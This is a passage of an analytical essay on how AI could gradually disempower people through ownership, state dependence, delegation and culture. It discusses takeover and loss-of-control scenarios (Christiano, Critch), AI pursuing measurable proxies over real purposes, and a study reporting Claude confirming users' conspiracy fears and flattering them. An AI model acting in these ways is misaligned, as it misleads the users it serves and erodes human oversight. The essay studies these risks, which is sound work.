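Even if all of Anthropic's public investors voted the same way, they couldn't outvote the founders or choose most of the board. The offering was about 980 million shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so the 20% set aside for ordinary investors came to at most 196 million. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder keeps more, about 240 million including options. Together the founders have about 22% of the Class A shares, but their special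 share brings them to about 61% of the votes on general matters.

Anthropic says the arrangement lets it pursue its mission of benefiting humanity without pressure from investors. The trustees who choose most of the directors are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic also warns in the filing that its decisions may conflict with shareholders' financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Shareholders wouldn't quickly gain control after the founders left. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, a structure companies once commonly used to resist takeovers.

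The founders and trustees are human, so this is a concentration of power rather than disenfranchisement in Bales's sense. But millions of people could live on dividends from a company like this and have no influence over what its AI does. AI systems could also benefit from this separation of ownership from control, since they wouldn't need property rights to run a company or a trust. Trammell and Patel expect more wealth to go into family trusts that prevent heirs from spending it. If an AI managed such a trust under rules written by someone long dead, humans would still legally own the wealth, but no living person would direct it.

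### Who would keep their influence

Ownership would preserve everyone's influence only if nearly everyone held a substantial stake with real voting rights. The poorest half of American households own 1% of publicly traded shares, many people elsewhere own none, and Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote its founders. Most people would therefore lose their economic influence along with their wages, unless governments gave them capital and protected their right to use it.

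A few large owners and the people who control the leading AI companies could keep their influence for much longer. They can afford to reinvest nearly everything, and Davidson's argument works well for them as long as AI systems do what their owners want and the state enforces their claims. If AI systems can build up wealth of their own, or if owners merely approve decisions they can't judge, even these few could lose their influence. Millidge expects humanity's share of wealth to decline over decades or centuries, but thinks the practical point of no return could come long before people lose their majority share.

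## Would governments still answer to citizens they no longer need?

Without wages, most people would depend on governments for an income, and even shareholders would depend on them to enforce property rights. But governments would depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that needing citizens may do more than elections to keep governments in line. Democracies and dictatorships both need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, and even a secret police force needs officers. If AI could fill all of these roles, governments would have less reason to treat people well.

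Woodhouse, in *You Will Eat The Bugs*, takes the idea further using the sociologist Émile Durkheim's work. In a society of self-sufficient farmers, losing one household makes little difference to the rest. A modern economy is so specialised that a few thousand absent airport security officers can disrupt air travel across the United States. Durkheim thought modern societies treat individual rights as almost sacred because they rely so heavily on each person. Woodhouse concludes that these rights won't outlast that reliance, and adds that democracy is impossible where labour is cheap. The claim about democracy is too strong, because India has held competitive elections for most of the time since the 1950s despite very low wages.

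### Taxes, soldiers and officials

A government funded by income tax collects more when its citizens are healthy, educated and free to start businesses, so schools and fair courts help pay for themselves. It also relies on most people to pay voluntarily, since it can't send police to every address. Kulveit and colleagues think this need for capable citizens can change even a dictatorship. They count investment in education among the forces that turned South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations.

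If AI companies produced nearly everything, most tax revenue would come from them, and educating people would bring the government little or no return. Suppose the government paid every adult $30,000 a year out of taxes on AI companies and got $5,000 of that back in sales tax. A tax strike would be useless, because the government could stop the payments and save $25,000 per person. Redistribution would replace people's lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would also give the state economic power over them.

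Soldiers and police restrain governments in two ways. A government that badly mistreats the population its soldiers come from risks a coup, or an army that stands aside during a revolution. Individual soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Replacing soldiers with armed drones could weaken both restraints, because drones have no ties to the population, and AI surveillance could find the organisers of a protest before it begins. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* proposes restoring some restraint by building military AI that won't attack civilians or take part in a coup, and that needs several independent authorisations for extreme actions. Such a system might be more dependable than soldiers, who have often obeyed terrible orders. But somebody has to insist on these safeguards when the government buys the system, and a government planning a coup would have no reason to do so.

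Officials have power because no law covers every case. A caseworker can overlook a late form, a judge can take account of hardship, and a whole department can be slow to carry out a policy its staff consider cruel. AI could apply the same policy to millions of people overnight. Governments would have good reasons to want this, since AI officials wouldn't take bribes or build a following. Citizens would benefit from less corruption and faster services, but they would lose the people inside the state who might have taken their side. If AI also wrote the laws, citizens might need AI to understand them.

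### Armies and competition between states

The historian Charles Tilly argued that states developed more inclusive institutions because they relied on their people, and Kulveit and colleagues give the mass army as an example. A government that needs motivated soldiers has a reason to offer them political rights. Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21 in 1918, after conscripting many who couldn't vote. Military need can't be the whole explanation, though, because New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime and without expecting them to fight.

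According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes and his co-author Allan Dafoe argue that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. In their words, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". If a new technology makes a harsh kind of state the strongest, other states must copy it or risk defeat.

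In the ancient world, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and this elite dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. An army of AI-controlled drones would be closer to bronze, because whoever had the chips and factories could fight without mass support.

At the same workshop, Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI presented a rebuttal. He argued that if there are only two states, there is an equilibrium that maintains people's welfare, and neither state would gain by abandoning it alone. The two-state case is relevant because the United States and China are so far ahead of other countries in AI. But the two states might never reach that equilibrium.

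Competition may also put less pressure on welfare than MacInnes and Dafoe's argument suggests. In the earlier example of a fast-growing economy, after 20 years a government could pay everyone their old wages with 1.6% of output, so a rival that paid its people nothing would gain only a slight advantage. Competition puts much more pressure on people's right to make decisions, because a country that waits for a parliamentary vote before responding to an attack could lose a war.

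### What oil states show

The closest thing today to a government that doesn't need its citizens' work is a rentier state, which lives largely on income from abroad, typically from selling oil. Many researchers think such natural wealth harms a country's politics and economy, an effect they call the "resource curse". Woodhouse's example is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has trillions of dollars' worth of minerals and some of the world's poorest people. By analogy, the "intelligence curse" is the loss of any incentive to invest in people once AI produces the wealth.

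In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested the political part of the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and allowed for differences in income, religion and previous level of democracy. He estimated that a country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points because of its oil. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings the government less income.

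Ross found some support for the idea that taxes make governments accountable. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil on democracy by 17%. Allowing for government spending, which can buy off demands for reform, reduced it by 7%. So taxes appear to explain only a modest part of the effect. Ross also counted taxes on companies together with taxes on people, so we can't infer from his result how a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would behave.

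Comparisons between countries can mislead if oil states share something else, such as a history of weak institutions. One remedy is to compare each country only with its own past. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he acknowledged in a footnote. Haber and Menaldo's critique, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), centres on this problem. They collected data going back to 1800, followed countries over time, and found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule. In many of their calculations, resources seemed to help democracy.

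Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil income became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it. Andersen and Ross also found the effect when they compared countries with their own past.

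Haber and Menaldo also examined 53 resource-reliant countries one by one. They judged that resources had harmed democracy in eight at most, because the others had generally become more democratic. But most of the world had also become more democratic, so the relevant comparison is with countries without oil, which Andersen and Ross showed had made much more progress toward democracy over the same period.

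Their explanation suggests that the intelligence curse depends on who gets the profits from AI. If governments tax AI heavily, they could become as independent of their citizens as oil states did after nationalisation. If the companies keep the money, as foreign oil companies once did, governments may gain little independence, and citizens would worry more about the companies' power.

Scholars still disagree about the resource curse. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, report that findings differ considerably between regions and that there is substantial evidence against a political curse. The evidence for a political curse is also mainly about countries that remain dictatorships, so it is a weaker basis for predicting that an established democracy would collapse once its government no longer needed its people.

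### Norway, Botswana and Oman

Norway is the best-known country to find oil and remain democratic, and some evidence suggests this was more than luck. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares each of 12 countries that had an oil shock with a weighted combination of similar countries that did not. Oil harmed democracy in the long run in most cases, but not in countries that were already highly democratic. Ross's estimates suggest that oil also does less harm to democracy in richer countries. In a country of 20 million people, he estimated that a new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points if average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

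When Norway discovered oil, it already had a stable democracy, a capable civil service with little corruption, and a press that scrutinised the government. Its sovereign wealth fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Botswana shows that a country doesn't have to start out rich to stay democratic while relying on mineral wealth. It tops Ross's list of countries reliant on minerals other than fuel, and has held competitive elections since independence in 1966.

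Norway is only a partial test, however, because its government still needs Norwegians. Oil provides about 30% of its revenue, and people still teach in its schools, serve in its army and work on its oil rigs, whereas an AI economy might not need people for any of these jobs. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries that employ people. A government funded by AI might not have that reason, because AI need not run out.

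Dictatorships with similar oil wealth can treat their people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and had each kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how much rulers fear a revolt, which gives them a reason to share the money. If they are right, a dictator with AI surveillance and drones, who may have no revolt to fear, could let public services decline with little risk.

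### Would the rulers lose power too?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson agrees that states would have less incentive to look after people whose work had no value, and that most people could lose their political power. But he expects the leaders of states and AI companies to keep theirs if their AI systems do what they want. Power would then be concentrated among these leaders. This could happen without a coup, because they would only have to let competition continue while everyone else became less important.

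Davidson thinks these leaders could cooperate to stay in power because they would probably be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this situation, each side could gain by cheating once, but cooperation can last because the sides will meet again and can punish cheating. At worst, he suggests, leaders could wait in a bunker while their AI systems fought over the economy, then take control of whatever those systems had won.

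Kulveit replied that Davidson misunderstands how large institutions work. A few dozen people don't control a state, and the person nominally in charge often serves the institution rather than directing it. He expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution too. If the systems serve the state as a whole, no human has real power over them and officials approve whatever they propose. If the systems serve one person, such as the US president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

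Davidson asked why the people in office wouldn't notice the problem and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's two options also leave out a familiar arrangement, in which officials answer to a president, a parliament and courts under a constitution. AI systems could be built to answer to the same institutions. Humans would keep their influence as long as they could amend the constitution and the AI systems accepted the amendments.

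Another of Kulveit's co-authors thinks leaders might knowingly give up power in the long run. A president could accept a deal that made her rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which her AI would do as it pleased. Once some leaders accepted such deals, others might have to follow to keep up. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to divide the gains, and there may be no division they all consider fair. Davidson objected that a leader could simply hand over to an AI that represented her interests. That is a good answer if such an AI is available and just as competitive as the alternatives. If a less loyal AI wins more wars or makes more money, leaders could face the choice the co-author describes.

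Concentration of power would have many opponents. Qureshi, interviewing a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, objects that almost everyone would lose from it, including part of today's elite and the staff of AI companies that fall behind. The researcher accepts that this is the strongest objection, but thinks that economic losses would make people less able to resist and that confusion about what was true could keep them from noticing in time.

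### How kings became figureheads

Kulveit applies his comparison with the British monarchy to rulers as well as owners. If AI ran the state, presidents could end up like the King, keeping their titles but having almost no say in what was done in their name.

The participant who objected that British kings lost their power by force, not gradually and peacefully, pointed to what followed Charles I's execution. His son regained the throne but had to accept new limits, and James II's successor gave up most of the remaining royal powers. Louis XVI of France later resisted his own assembly and was guillotined. On this account, British monarchs gave up the rest of their power peacefully only after these examples. An equivalent history for AI would be an AI takeover rather than gradual disempowerment, because it would begin with AI systems taking some countries by force, after which leaders elsewhere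 would surrender without a fight.

This is a strong objection to using the monarchy as an example of gradual loss, but the history also supports the view that people have power over a ruler who depends on them. Charles I recalled Parliament in 1640 because he needed money for a war, and Parliament used that need against him. Another participant noted that medieval kings had always relied on powerful nobles, who could remove a king they disliked. A future president would rely on AI systems and the companies that run them. If the companies used that reliance to make demands, a different group of humans would gain power. If the AI systems made demands of their own, the president might face something like Parliament's revolt.

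Drift is also more plausible for a president than it was for a king. Charles I knew what Parliament wanted from him and could refuse, but a president who accepted good advice from AI every day might never face a demand to give up power, and so might never have a reason to resist.

### What honest elections could still do

Voters don't need a job to remove a government. Retired people produce little and rarely serve in the army, but politicians compete for their votes and hesitate to cut their pensions. As long as officials counted the ballots honestly and losing governments left office, unemployed citizens could elect leaders who taxed AI companies, gave everyone shares in them or banned the police from using AI to track protesters. Even if they had lost nearly all their economic power, they could use the law to win some of it back.

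Pensioners, though, have allies whose labour the country still needs, because today's workers expect to retire one day. If nobody worked, voters would have no such allies, and their power would rest entirely on other people's willingness to respect election results. Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments would have less to lose by rolling back civil liberties once citizens contributed little. Norway and Botswana give some reason for hope because their democracies survived the discovery of new wealth, but both countries still needed many of their citizens at the time.

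A president who loses an election today can stay in office only if soldiers and officials help him, and some may refuse. If AI systems guarded the ministries and ran the tax office, the outcome would depend on whom those systems obeyed. Their developers would have to settle this before the election, for example by designing them to obey only the certified winner. Voters are in the best position to demand such rules while governments still need their work, because they can strike if a government refuses.

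Even an honest election gives people influence only over their own government. If the leading AI companies were all in the United States and China, voters in Kenya or Portugal could change their country's laws but not the decisions that mattered most to their future. People in countries without free and fair elections would first have to win the right to vote from governments that needed them less each year. Since 1980, dictatorships with oil income have been much slower to become democracies.

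## Why would people hand decisions and culture over to AI that does as it is told?

Most presidents, officials and company owners would probably say they wanted to keep reviewing AI's decisions. But reviewing takes time, and a competitor that skips it can act first. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that give AI more control. This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions.

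### How a firm stops checking

Imagine a freight company that bids for haulage jobs. At first its AI suggests a price for each job and a manager decides. She handles 30 bids a day and can spend 15 minutes on each. She knows which customers pay late, and she sometimes overrules the AI.

The AI's prices turn out to be better than hers, so the company bids for more jobs. Once the AI is preparing 600 bids a day, she has 45 seconds for each. She still clicks "approve", but she can only look for obvious mistakes. When she overrules the AI, the company usually loses money, so she does it less and less.

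Later the customers use AI to buy haulage, and their offers expire within seconds, so the company lets its own AI close deals alone and combine them with fuel contracts, insurance and the resale of empty space on return trips. No single price makes sense without the others. The manager now gets a monthly report written by the AI. If profits rise, she can't tell whether the AI has found a better strategy or taken on a hidden risk. She could spend a week reconstructing one deal and learn little about the thousands of others.

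The AI has not disobeyed anyone, but the company can't easily go back. Suppose a typical job sells for $100 and costs $97, including $2 for human checks. A rival that drops the checks spends $95. It can charge $96 and still make a profit, while a company that matches this price and keeps checking loses $1 on every job.

The pressure is weaker if checking takes little effort. The manager could examine one deal in a hundred, much as an auditor checks only some invoices. That works only while she can recognise a bad deal, an ability she loses in the last stage. A law could also require every company to keep a person involved in certain decisions, so that none of them gained by dropping the checks. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the rules currently favour AI, because employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but have few such costs for machines. Companies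 also have less reason to train people for work they expect AI to take over, which leaves fewer people who could check the AI's work.

Public agencies rarely go bankrupt for being slow, so the pressure on them to hand decisions to AI comes from backlogs and budgets. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that agencies will come to treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck, and that each time they bypass their staff, the staff will become less able to judge the next case. Sahoo's evidence is a simulation, so it shows that this spiral follows from the model's assumptions, not that it is happening in any real agency.

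Finance may be one of the first areas people stop understanding. According to Mint, the historian Yuval Noah Harari compares our likely position in ten years to that of cows and chickens, whose lives depend on a financial system they don't know exists. He expects AI to create increasingly complex financial products, and thinks that in a crash, policymakers who don't understand what is happening might have to do what AI advises. The ten-year date is a guess, but regulators already struggled in 2008 to understand mortgage products that people had designed.

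In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Paul Christiano compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. After hiring them, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to dismiss them. Perfectly obedient AI wouldn't resist being switched off, but people would still depend on it too much to do so. Kaczynski described this kind of dependence in the passage that troubled Bill Joy.

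### Aiming at what can be measured

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how AI could pursue the targets people gave it and still produce a society nobody wanted. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that people can measure quickly. If a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice, its AI can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to score the answer.

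Many institutions have a similar gap between what they measure and what they are for. Police can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging victims from coming forward. A company can raise its profits with better products or by manipulating its customers and regulators. An investor may want to use her fortune to improve the world, but her AI advisers may find it easier to convince her that she has done so. People already take such shortcuts, but Christiano worries that AI will find many more of them and that people will be worse at spotting them.

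For a while people could respond with better measures, such as surveys that ask a random sample of residents whether they have been victims of crime. But as the systems became more complex, people would need AI to find faults and design new measures, and they would have to train that AI on something measurable too. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile many people would be getting richer, and experts could honestly disagree about whether things were going well. Christiano suspects there might never be a point when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

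This scenario requires AI that pursues the measure instead of the purpose behind it. Such AI is misaligned with the people who use it, but it doesn't have to seek power or break any rules. Christiano describes a separate danger from AI that seeks influence for its own sake, which could lead to an AI takeover. Better training could prevent the first scenario if it taught AI to pursue goals that people can't easily score.

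### Companies that serve no one

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Andrew Critch (2021) imagines a whole economy slipping out of human control. It begins with software that advises managers on how to make more profitable decisions. The software soon does most of the managers' work, including settling some staff disputes, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities start trading mainly with one another. Together with robotic factories, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. The human workers at these companies leave with generous retirement packages.

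The companies then switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely keep it content. By the time people are sure that the companies' goals conflict with their own, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. In Critch's ending, the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people die out, but people lose control long before that.

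Critch also describes versions in which engineers lose their jobs before managers, or in which banks automate and keep up. The result is the same, because whoever automates further gains a competitive advantage. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one member from getting there. Fixing one AI system or one company might therefore achieve little.

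The story is less clear about what goes wrong inside each company. A company could automate everything, trade at full speed and still spend its profits as its shareholders wished. If its AI chief executive really served the board, it would also warn the board where things were heading. Speed alone doesn't explain why the benefits stop reaching people, so the companies' goals must also have drifted.

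Boards might cause this drift themselves. A board might meet its AI chief executive every week to correct its course, then every year, then never, because rivals that skip the meetings act faster. If the AI handed work to new systems 100 times, and each handover preserved 99% of what the board wanted, only about 37% would be left. This calculation assumes that the errors compound and that nobody corrects them, but honest AI could help people find them.

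Kulveit and Tom Davidson also disagree about how obedient AI could be and still sideline people, in the discussion under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit thinks it could happen with AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and that resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terribly bad. Davidson, who welcomes delegation to well-aligned AI, would worry much less about such AI than about AI that seeks power.

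One of Kulveit's co-authors argues that solving alignment might not be enough. If the safest AI is much slower or less capable, companies may know how to build it and still choose something else. The freight company would face the same choice as it did with human checks, between a system it can trust and one that wins more jobs. How much performance safe AI would have to give up therefore matters in all these scenarios. If it performs almost as well as the alternatives, competition gives companies little reason to use anything less safe.

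### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture, in which they include beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media. They think of ideas as competing to spread. A recipe spreads because it is useful to cooks. A conspiracy theory can spread while harming the people who believe it, but an idea that ruins or kills its believers eventually has no one left to pass it on. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had several thousand members in 19th-century America and now have a handful.

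This limit has never been strict, and murderous ideologies have lasted for decades. It mainly rules out ideas that would destroy any society that adopted them. Davidson agrees that it has constrained culture so far, and that it would stop applying once people's work was no longer needed. AI could write an ideology's books, recommend them and argue for them online, even if the ideology's human followers were too ill or too few to do so.

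A moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. It is an early example of an idea that spreads easily through machines. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it didn't have to benefit anyone to spread.

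AI could also test new ideas much faster than people learn to resist them. Societies took years to become wary of spam and the effects of social media, and they might have far less time to adjust to propaganda that adapts to each reader.

People could lose influence over culture even if their own art flourished. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to what has happened to many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. Human novelists and musicians could likewise have devoted followings while AI produced most of what people read, heard and discussed.

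### Do human audiences still choose?

Davidson replies that even if AI supplies most culture, people will control the demand for it as long as they have most of the money. He thinks few people would adopt an ideology in favour of human extinction, because people have a strong instinct to stay alive. He admits that AI could exploit people's weaknesses, as addictive apps already do. But he expects the victims to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy the people who are flourishing.

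Kulveit thinks this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely determines what they want. He gives the example of anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan. Their owners have almost no money, but he says they influence right-wing debate in the United States and even Elon Musk's views. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produced the culture. Duvenaud pointed out that humans already produce clickbait for money, and that companies would compete to have their AI produce more of it.

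Another participant made a better case for the audience, arguing that AI could let readers choose the message they prefer without giving up entertaining writing. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire even though he attacked its privileges, because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were as witty. With AI, wit would no longer be scarce. Even if only 1% of the AI systems producing content argued for keeping people in charge, their work could be about as entertaining as the rest.

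Music is a partial test of whether people will hand culture over to AI. Deezer, a French streaming service, received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, and on peak days they made up more than half of new uploads, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*. But they accounted for only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer says that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Across the whole catalogue, 8% of streams were fraudulent, according to CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026). Fraudsters typically use bots to play AI tracks repeatedly and collect the royalties.

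If 85% of the streams are fraudulent, real listening to AI music makes up only 0.15–0.45% of all streams. The previous year, Deezer put AI music at about 0.5% of streams and fraud at up to 70% of those, according to Arab News' *Deezer launches free AI music detector for users of major streaming platforms*. At 70%, real listening was about 0.15% of all streams. Most of the growth could therefore have come from bots, and people may be listening to hardly more AI music than before. This supports Davidson's view that flooding a market doesn't win over its audience.

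However, listeners were not choosing freely. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and had excluded more than 42 million by October, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). New tracks also compete with decades of familiar songs, so a small share of streams would be normal for many new human musicians too.

Most listeners also can't tell whether they are choosing AI music. In a blind test reported by Deezer (2026), 97% couldn't distinguish it from human music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users don't think they have any fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but that 57% do, according to Deezer's internal data. In the same survey, 72% wanted to know when a platform recommended such music. Many people evidently care whether a human made a song, but they can't act on that preference unless someone else labels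 the music, so their influence depends on the companies that run the platforms. If a service made more money by recommending unlabeled AI music, its listeners might never notice.

### What people already ask AI to decide

Conversations with chatbots test the argument about culture more directly than songs do, since a song probably does little to change anyone's values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how such conversations might weaken people's judgment. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two have co-written work with Kulveit. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest, so that nobody had to read users' private messages. On a test set, more than 95% of the ratings, which used a four-level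 scale, were within one level of a human's.

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose a developer wants to clear a forest. A resident could be disempowered if an AI convinced her that the forest was only scrub, if it pressured her into valuing the development more than she otherwise would, or if she let it write a public comment that didn't express her view. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a driver is not disempowered just by relying on satellite navigation.

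The researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user's regret after sending a message the AI had written.

| What the conversations contained | Share |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
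| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% |

Severe cases are rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs. But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed users' fears that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In others, it declared a user's partner "toxic", or wrote every message in a courtship and specified how many hours to wait before replying. Users usually asked for this help, and few argued with the answers.

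Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics. The rest may have come from new versions of Claude released at about that time, from users becoming more willing to confide in it, or from a change in who left ratings, but the data can't separate these explanations.

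Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but not when they had acted on the AI's advice and showed signs of regret. This is a small version of the problem Christiano described, since a thumbs-up is easier to measure than a user's long-term interests. A company that trained its AI only to earn approval could make it worse for its users. When the researchers tested one of the models Anthropic uses to score answers during training, it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

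We can learn little from these findings about who controls society. The researchers looked at single conversations with one company's chatbot and couldn't follow users afterwards. They didn't study the firms and agencies where delegation would matter most. They note that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the kind of disempowerment they measured. The freight manager could have accurate beliefs and act on her own values and still have no influence over her company's deals, while someone who let a chatbot run his love life could still vote, strike and sit on a board.

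Other research suggests that people act on what AI tells them. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found in a randomised trial, cited by Sharma and colleagues, that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that the advice does not improve their well-being. In an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), writing with the help of an opinionated language model changed the opinions people expressed in their texts. This matters for politics because some British members of parliament appear to use AI to help write their speeches.

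The evidence on companionship is mixed. In conversations where users showed strong attachment to Claude, they most often treated it as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied an online forum for people with AI partners and found that several had first used the AI for practical tasks and became attached unintentionally. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that people who consulted a flattering AI about a real conflict became less willing to make peace with the other person. If that effect is common, AI could weaken the friendships and alliances through which people act together, even if each person felt well supported.

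## Could augmented humans keep up, and what would that mean for everyone else?

People who fall behind AI could try to raise their abilities. They might work more closely with AI, connect their brains to computers, choose or edit their children's genes, or run their minds as software. These methods could preserve anyone's influence only if they worked before AI had taken over the important decisions.

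### Teams of people and AI

A person with an AI assistant still counts as unaugmented, but the two together might outperform AI alone. Chess players have tested this the longest. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a year later Kasparov began promoting matches in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers, because they were better at getting useful answers from their programs. Kevin Kelly reports in *The Inevitable* (2016) that in a similar event in 2014, human-computer teams won 53 games and computers alone won 42.

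Teams of humans and chess programs had an advantage over programs alone because people could steer the programs away from positions they misjudged. This advantage shrank as programs improved and misjudged fewer positions. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days to consider a move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws, which leaves a person little to add. The teams' advantage therefore lasted perhaps 15 to 20 years after Deep Blue's victory. We can't date its end more exactly because few large tournaments have tested it since.

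Experiments on other kinds of work are less encouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. They tended to fall short of the better partner when making decisions and did better when creating something, such as text. Adding AI helped when the person was the stronger partner, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was stronger. If AI were better at every task, it would be the stronger partner in every pair.

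The difficulty for a person working with an AI is knowing when to overrule it. Suppose the AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the person 70%, and their mistakes are independent. They would disagree on 34% of the questions. If the person always knew which of them was right, the pair would score 97%. If the person settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, the pair would score 80%, which is worse than the AI's 90% on its own.

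Those experiments appeared between 2020 and 2023, when AI was much weaker. Trials with a later model, GPT-4, had similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Access to GPT-4 barely improved their scores, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. In a 2025 trial of 92 doctors making treatment decisions, those with GPT-4 did better than those without it, but only about as well as GPT-4 alone. Written cases don't test whether doctors can examine patients or persuade them to take their pills, so doctors may contribute more in a real clinic.

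All these scores measure how well a team reaches a goal that somebody has already set. A chess team's goal is always to win, whereas Levent Alpöge chose which version of the Riemann hypothesis he and Claude would work on. A person who sets the goal can keep some influence even if her involvement makes the team slightly worse, as long as her competitors don't force her out.

### Brain-computer interfaces

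Elon Musk has said that people have a "bandwidth problem" because they communicate with computers through their fingers. His company Neuralink makes brain implants that he hopes will let people live in symbiosis with AI. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, predict that with an implant Musk would communicate with a computer at about the same speed as he does now, because the brain itself is slow.

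They measure behaviour in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, and the typist works at 10 bits/s. Professional players of the video game StarCraft also manage about 10, and a record-holder who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18. Some activities are faster, such as reading at 28 to 45 bits/s, but the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits/s.

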